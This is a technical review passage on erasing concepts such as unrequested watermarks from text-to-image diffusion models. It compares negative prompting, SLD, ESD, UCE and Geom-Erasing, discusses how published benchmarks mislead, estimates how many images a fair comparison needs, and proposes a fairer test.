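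$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,n)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,p)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,n)\big]$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $n$ the negative prompt and $s$ the guidance strength. The same formula holds for the network's running estimate of the finished picture. Suppose that estimate contains glasses at strength 1 with the ordinary prompt and 1.5 with the negative prompt "glasses". At $s=7.5$ the result is $1.5+7.5(1-1.5)=-2.25$, and the glasses disappear. Now suppose a watermark has begun to form, and the estimate contains it at strength 1 in both runs because the word "watermark" makes no difference. The result is $1+7.5\times0=1$, and the watermark stays.

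Safe latent diffusion (SLD) keeps the empty prompt and adds a third run. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, describe the unwanted content in a text $S$ and use

$$\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(p)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)-\mu\,(\epsilon_\theta(S)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing))\big]$$

The method sets $\mu$ separately for each number in the estimate, using zero where the prompt doesn't push the estimate towards $S$. It starts a few steps late to preserve the picture's layout. SLD needs no separate classifier because it relies on what the model has learned about $S$, but this reliance is a weakness for concepts that prompts cannot elicit. If the text "watermark" gives the same estimate as the empty prompt, the last bracket is zero and SLD has no effect.

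Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, build a similar correction into the weights. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the concept's name $c$. The model generates its own partly denoised training pictures from $c$, and 1,000 training steps move its output towards

$$\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t)\big]$$

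where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\eta$ for the strength of the removal. If the name evokes nothing, the bracket is again zero, and the model learns to treat "watermark" as if the user had typed nothing. But typing nothing doesn't prevent watermarks.

One version of ESD, ESD-x, retrains the cross-attention layers, which depend directly on the prompt. Another, ESD-u, retrains the other layers. In an example with two similar pictures of a car, the self-attention layers contributed to the car whether or not the prompt contained the word "car". ESD-u can therefore affect things the prompt doesn't mention, but its training target still comes from the concept's name.

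Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new weights directly, without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edit the matrices that turn the prompt embedding into cross-attention keys and values. For each matrix $W$, they minimise

$$\sum_{i\in E}\big\|Wc_i-W^{\text{old}}c_i^*\big\|^2+\sum_{j\in P}\big\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\big\|^2$$

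Here $c_i$ is the embedding of a name to remove, $c_i^*$ is the embedding of its replacement (such as "art" for an artist's name), and $c_j$ is the embedding of a concept to keep. The minimum has an exact formula, and the edit takes less than a minute. Removing 100 artists' styles hardly affected image quality (an FID of 15.1, compared with 14.5 for the original model), but removing 500 raised FID to 72.4.

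An invented example with two-number embeddings shows why this doesn't help with unrequested watermarks. Let "watermark" be (1, 0) and "photo" (0, 1), and let the old matrix pass its input through unchanged. Replacing "watermark" with "photo" while keeping "photo" gives

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which sends both words to (0, 1). The word "watermark" now acts like "photo". But a caption that contains only "photo" gives the same keys and values as before and therefore, from the same starting noise, the same picture with the same watermark.

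Closed-form edits have other limits. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) explains that UCE suits models with linear cross-attention projections, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) reports that such edits often fail on Stable Diffusion XL.

Name-based edits can change something the prompt doesn't mention if some other prompt produces the alternative. For example, TIME, the method that UCE extends, moves "a pack of roses", which usually gives red roses, towards "a pack of blue roses". Similarly, in the early versions of Stable Diffusion that drew Getty's watermark, one could redirect "news photo" to "photo", though this would affect more than the watermark.

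Removal methods that add reference images to text can still depend on the concept's name. *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combines text and reference images to remove concepts such as churches. GPT-5.0 expands "church" into phrases like "gothic church", and an unedited model generates the reference images from prompts such as "a photo of a church". If the name were "watermark", most of the reference images would probably have no watermark.

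### Giving the model the missing labels

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct trial of removing concepts that the model draws unasked. A 2025 survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, treats such concepts as a newer and harder target for removal and cites Liu and colleagues' method, Geom-Erasing, as a way to deal with them. It works as follows:

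1. A detector finds the concept in each training picture and estimates its position.
2. The method divides the picture into a grid and creates a new token for every cell.
3. If a picture contains the concept, the method adds the concept's name to the caption, followed by the tokens for the cells it covers.
4. Training on these captions teaches the model what the tokens refer to. The loss gives less weight to the covered cells, so the model learns more from the clean parts.
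5. During generation, the learned tokens serve as a negative prompt.

In one test, Liu and colleagues left the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5 unchanged and trained only the new tokens, using 5,000 prompts that had produced watermarks. In three others, they trained the model further on pictures that contained watermarks, QR codes or text. The table shows the percentage of generated images in which a detector found the concept.

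| Method | Watermarks, original model | Watermarks, after further training | QR codes, after further training | Text, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 11.1 | 30.4 | 74.6 | 71.8 |
| Negative prompt | 11.1 | 27.7 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| SLD | 9.9 | 32.6 | 70.3 | 66.1 |
| ESD | 11.3 | 29.0 | 17.6 | 38.1 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10.8 | 30.8 | 80.4 | 74.8 |
| Geom-Erasing | 7.3 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 13.5 |

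Forget-Me-Not, another name-based method, weakens the cross-attention between the concept and the picture. None of the name-based methods reduced the original model's watermarks much, and the negative prompt did not change the watermark rate at all.

Results from Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, suggest that name-based methods can work even when the prompt doesn't mention the concept. They tested removal of dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, partly with prompts that describe a typical setting without naming the target. The original model drew the target in 58.7% of these images on average. SLD lowered that to 0.5% and UCE to 10.5%. By contrast, SLD lowered the watermark rate in Liu and colleagues' test only from 11.1% to 9.9%. The two tests used different model versions and perhaps different settings, but the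 most likely reason for the difference is that the word "horse" makes the model draw horses, while "watermark" doesn't make it draw watermarks.

ESD did much better on QR codes and text than on watermarks. Liu and colleagues note that ESD trains the model away from its own images, whether or not they contain the concept. When about three quarters of those images contain a QR code, this training removes many QR codes, but also much else. FID rose from 65.8 to 91.0. Stable Diffusion may also have known the words "QR code" and "text" before the extra training, which would help ESD target those concepts.

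The QR-code figures need some caution. Only a quarter of the training pictures had a QR code, yet the detector found one in 74.6% of generated images. The model may have overfitted because the training set had only about 800 cartoons, or the detector may have mistaken other patterns for QR codes. For both QR codes and text, the detector that labelled the training pictures also scored the results, so Geom-Erasing could have learned to avoid whatever that detector flags, including patterns it flags by mistake.

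### Why Geom-Erasing works

In the watermark test with further training, Liu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. Without a negative prompt, naming the watermark in the captions, the step described earlier, lowered the rate to 17%, adding location tokens lowered it to 7.4%, and changing the loss lowered it to 7.2%. Using the word as a negative prompt gave 7.0%, and adding the location tokens gave 5.0%.

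Most of the improvement therefore came from better captions. Once the captions mark every detected watermark, a caption without marks describes a clean picture, so the model can learn to draw one from such a caption. The marked positions don't have to be precise. When Liu and colleagues shifted the marked cells at random, the method still worked until the overlap with the original area (shared area divided by total area covered) fell below about 0.4.

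The test on the original model is different because the weights stayed fixed, so only the learned tokens in the negative prompt could have changed the model's behavior. The fall from 11.1% to 7.3% therefore suggests that some inputs to the text encoder do affect watermarks, even though the word "watermark" doesn't. The learned tokens don't correspond to any ordinary word, and Liu and colleagues don't report whether putting them in the positive prompt produces a watermark. That test would show directly whether the prompt embedding can produce watermarks in the unedited model.

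Geom-Erasing succeeds by making the concept promptable. It doesn't search for neurons or features, so its success isn't evidence that such a search would work.

Negative prompting is still an important baseline for any internal method. Geom-Erasing used thousands of images with the concept marked, while the methods it was compared with used only the concept's name. If a neuron method used the same labelled images and beat a negative prompt, the labels might explain the whole difference.

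### How published comparisons mislead

Standard tests mostly use prompts that name the target. *M-ErasureBench*, by Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), includes five templates such as "A photo of TARGET", each with 30 random seeds, for ten kinds of object and animal. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the target in 96.1% of images, compared with 26.5% after removal with ESD and 18.5% with UCE. But a model that no longer links the word "airplane" to airplanes would also score low, even if it still added them to pictures of the sky. If a concept's name doesn't evoke it, the score would already be low before removal, so the test couldn't show whether removal worked.

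An edit can also change a text-image similarity score for the wrong reason. The score usually comes from CLIP, so a score for watermarks depends on how well CLIP learned the word. Even for familiar objects, CLIP can disagree with a classifier. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven removal methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles. One of them, gradient ascent, trains the model to get worse at drawing the target. It was the least successful of the seven when measured by average CLIP similarity to the target's name, but the second most successful when measured by a classifier, which recognised the target in only 0.6% of images.

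Researchers also often use CLIP scores to measure damage to other images, comparing pictures with their captions across a large collection of everyday scenes. Li and colleagues object that most of these scenes have little to do with the removed concept, so the average score can hide damage to closely related concepts. For example, if removing watermarks also damaged shop signs, the score might barely change.

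Internal methods often have an extra advantage because researchers tune them on prompts like those in the test, as with ConceptPrune and SAeUron. Tuning can matter more than the choice of method. In Baker's comparison of two methods, searching for the best strength raised SAeUron's removal rate by 21.5 percentage points, about twice the largest gap between the methods.

### How many images a rare concept needs

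A test with named objects may start from a rate near 100%, so even a modest number of images shows a large effect. With watermarks, most images are clean to begin with. Suppose the true rate is 11% before an edit and 5% after it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop (80% power) at the 5% significance level, each method needs

$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

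images, where $p_1=0.11$, $p_2=0.05$ and $\bar p=0.08$ is their average. The bracket comes to about $0.752+0.320=1.072$. Its square divided by $0.06^2$ is about 319, so each method needs roughly 320 images.

With 150 images per method, the number that *M-ErasureBench* uses for each class, the chance of detecting the same drop would be slightly below half. Comparing two good methods takes far more images, about 2,200 per method if one leaves watermarks in 7% of images and the other in 5%.

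The calculation assumes a perfect detector. If the detector missed one watermark in ten and wrongly flagged 3% of clean images, it would flag 12.6% of images before the edit and 7.4% after it. Because this drop is smaller, each method would need about 515 images. The formula also assumes that the images are independent. Ten images from one caption provide less information than ten images from ten captions, so the safest choice is one image per caption.

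### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

A lower count doesn't show what happened to the concept inside the model. Lu and colleagues distinguish two possibilities. In *guidance-based avoidance*, the model steers towards something else but may still be able to draw the concept. *Destruction-based removal* makes the model unlikely to draw it under any conditions.

Ordinary prompts barely separate the two, because with all seven methods the target was recognisable in at most 4.4% of the resulting images. Lu and colleagues therefore gradually strengthened some of the edits and watched what the model drew when prompted for the target. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures tended to settle on one alternative. (Task vectors are made by training the model to draw the concept better, and the weights are then moved in the opposite direction.) With ESD, the pictures became more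 varied, like those from an empty prompt. This fits the ESD formula, in which the model learns to ignore the concept's name. But the evidence is only suggestive, since a model that avoids a concept can also settle on one replacement.

Lu et al. and Weng et al. both found that concepts a method removes by name can also persist in the model and reappear by other routes.

The methods that came closest to destroying the target concept did more damage to unrelated ones. A classifier still recognised unrelated concepts in 75.0% of images after UCE and in 70–71% after the two versions of ESD. The figure was 60.4% after task vectors, 52.2% after gradient ascent, and 52.8% after STEREO, which trains the model to resist attempts to bring the concept back. Lu and colleagues stress that the division isn't strict. STEREO and task vectors looked like destruction in some tests but not in others.

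Editing neurons or features doesn't guarantee that the concept is destroyed either. Kowalczuk and colleagues showed that pruning can stop a caption from producing a memorised image while the image stays in the network. Avoidance might be good enough for someone who only wants clean pictures, provided that it works when the prompt doesn't mention watermarks. The difference between avoiding a concept and destroying it matters much more to someone who wants to know whether a search has isolated the concept.

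### Concepts that share the same space

Wang and colleagues argue that some of the damage to other concepts is unavoidable. They recorded the activations of a cross-attention layer at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and defined an overlap coefficient $\kappa$, the share of the target concept's activation region that other concepts also occupy. They estimate $\kappa$ as the share of the target's samples that lie close to a sample from a related concept. The estimate is 0.89 for dogs, whose related concepts include puppies and labradors, and 0.27 for castles.

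From this they derive a lower limit on the damage:

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average shift in activations for prompts about other concepts, $\varepsilon$ is the highest chance that any prompt still produces the target, and $L$ caps how fast the chance of drawing a concept can change as the activations shift. With complete removal ($\varepsilon=0$) and $L=0.0034$, the limit is about 262 for dogs and 79 for castles. Wang and colleagues measured average shifts of 257 and 76 for related concepts after STEREO. They worked out $L$ from these measurements, so the close match isn't an independent check, although almost the same value of $L$ fits all five targets.

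The proof makes the strong assumption that a successful edit must shift every activation in the target's region, including any from prompts about a related concept. A method that distinguished horses from donkeys in a different layer might not need to shift them all, so the experiments are more convincing than the theorem.

Those experiments cover 13 removal methods. Two of them, SAeUron and TRUST, select internal units, and TRUST retrains neurons associated with the target. The table compares these two with some of the others. The last column shows how well the model still drew related concepts, with the original model set to 100.

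| Method | What it changes | Images free of the target when named (%) | Related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | Cross-attention weights | 80.6 | 88.6 |
| ESD | Weights, by training | 80.7 | 80.6 |
| SLD | Guidance during generation | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| STEREO | Weights, by training | 99.8 | 18.0 |
| TRUST | Selected neurons | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| SAeUron | SAE features | 78.4 | 59.0 |

No method scored both above 90 on removal and above 80 on related concepts. TRUST balanced the two measures relatively well, but CPE, which adds small trained gates to the attention layers, was comparable, with 99.6 on removal and 71.9 on related concepts. SAeUron did worse than UCE on both measures, though its results varied widely between targets and its dictionary didn't cover castles. Internal edits as a group therefore have no clear advantage for concepts that the model draws on request.

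STEREO did more damage when the overlap was greater. Related concepts scored 32.0 after STEREO removed castles, 14.7 after it removed horses and 1.8 after it removed dogs. Tests of four methods on five more targets showed the same trend, but more weakly. On Stable Diffusion XL, ESD also did the most damage when it removed the target with the most overlap. Wang and colleagues couldn't measure overlap usefully on FLUX, which has no separate cross-attention layers. But ESD still reduced the scores of related concepts on FLUX to between 35.6 and 40.5, while those of unrelated concepts stayed above 95.

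All of these targets are objects. Nobody seems to have measured which concepts overlap with watermarks, but lettering and logos are the obvious candidates. An edit that removes watermarks without affecting either would be better evidence of isolation than a low watermark count alone.

### A fairer test

A fair comparison would give every method the same information and then look for the concept in images whose prompts don't name it. For watermarks in an early version of Stable Diffusion, it could work like this:

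1. **Measure the base rate.** Generate one image from each of several hundred ordinary captions that don't mention watermarks, and count the watermarks with a detector. Use new captions and the same starting noise to test every method.
2. **Share the labels.** Sort a separate set of generated images with a detector and make the results available to every method. Neuron and feature searches can use them as proposed earlier, and Geom-Erasing can learn its tokens from them. Name-based methods should also get the best prompt that anyone has found, such as "news photo".
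3. **Score with one independent detector.** Use the same detector for every method, but not the one that supplied the labels. People should check some of the images without knowing which method produced them.
4. **Match the damage.** Adjust the strength of each method until all of them change clean images by the same amount, then compare the watermark rates. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting removal and damage together, with related concepts chosen by how much their activations overlap with the target's. For watermarks, the test should include shop signs and book covers.
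5. **Include random edits.** For SAE features, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, use a control that assigns the same set of strengths, in shuffled order, to an equal number of other features. A name-based method could have a similar control with an unrelated word such as "teapot", and Geom-Erasing could learn its tokens from shuffled labels.

The same test should also include an implicit concept whose name works, such as the Eiffel Tower. In *Erasing with Precision* (2025), Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe when prompted for a musician in front of "a landmark of Paris". Researchers could try to remove the tower and test the result with similar prompts. If name-based methods removed the tower but not the watermarks, and an internal edit removed both at the same level of damage, the internal edit would have an advantage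 where the name fails.

A comparison with Geom-Erasing would then help explain that advantage. If Geom-Erasing removed as many watermarks as the internal edit, the advantage would probably come mostly from the labelled images. If the internal edit removed clearly more, while using the same labels and doing the same damage, that would be good evidence that searching inside the network adds something that better labelling can't.
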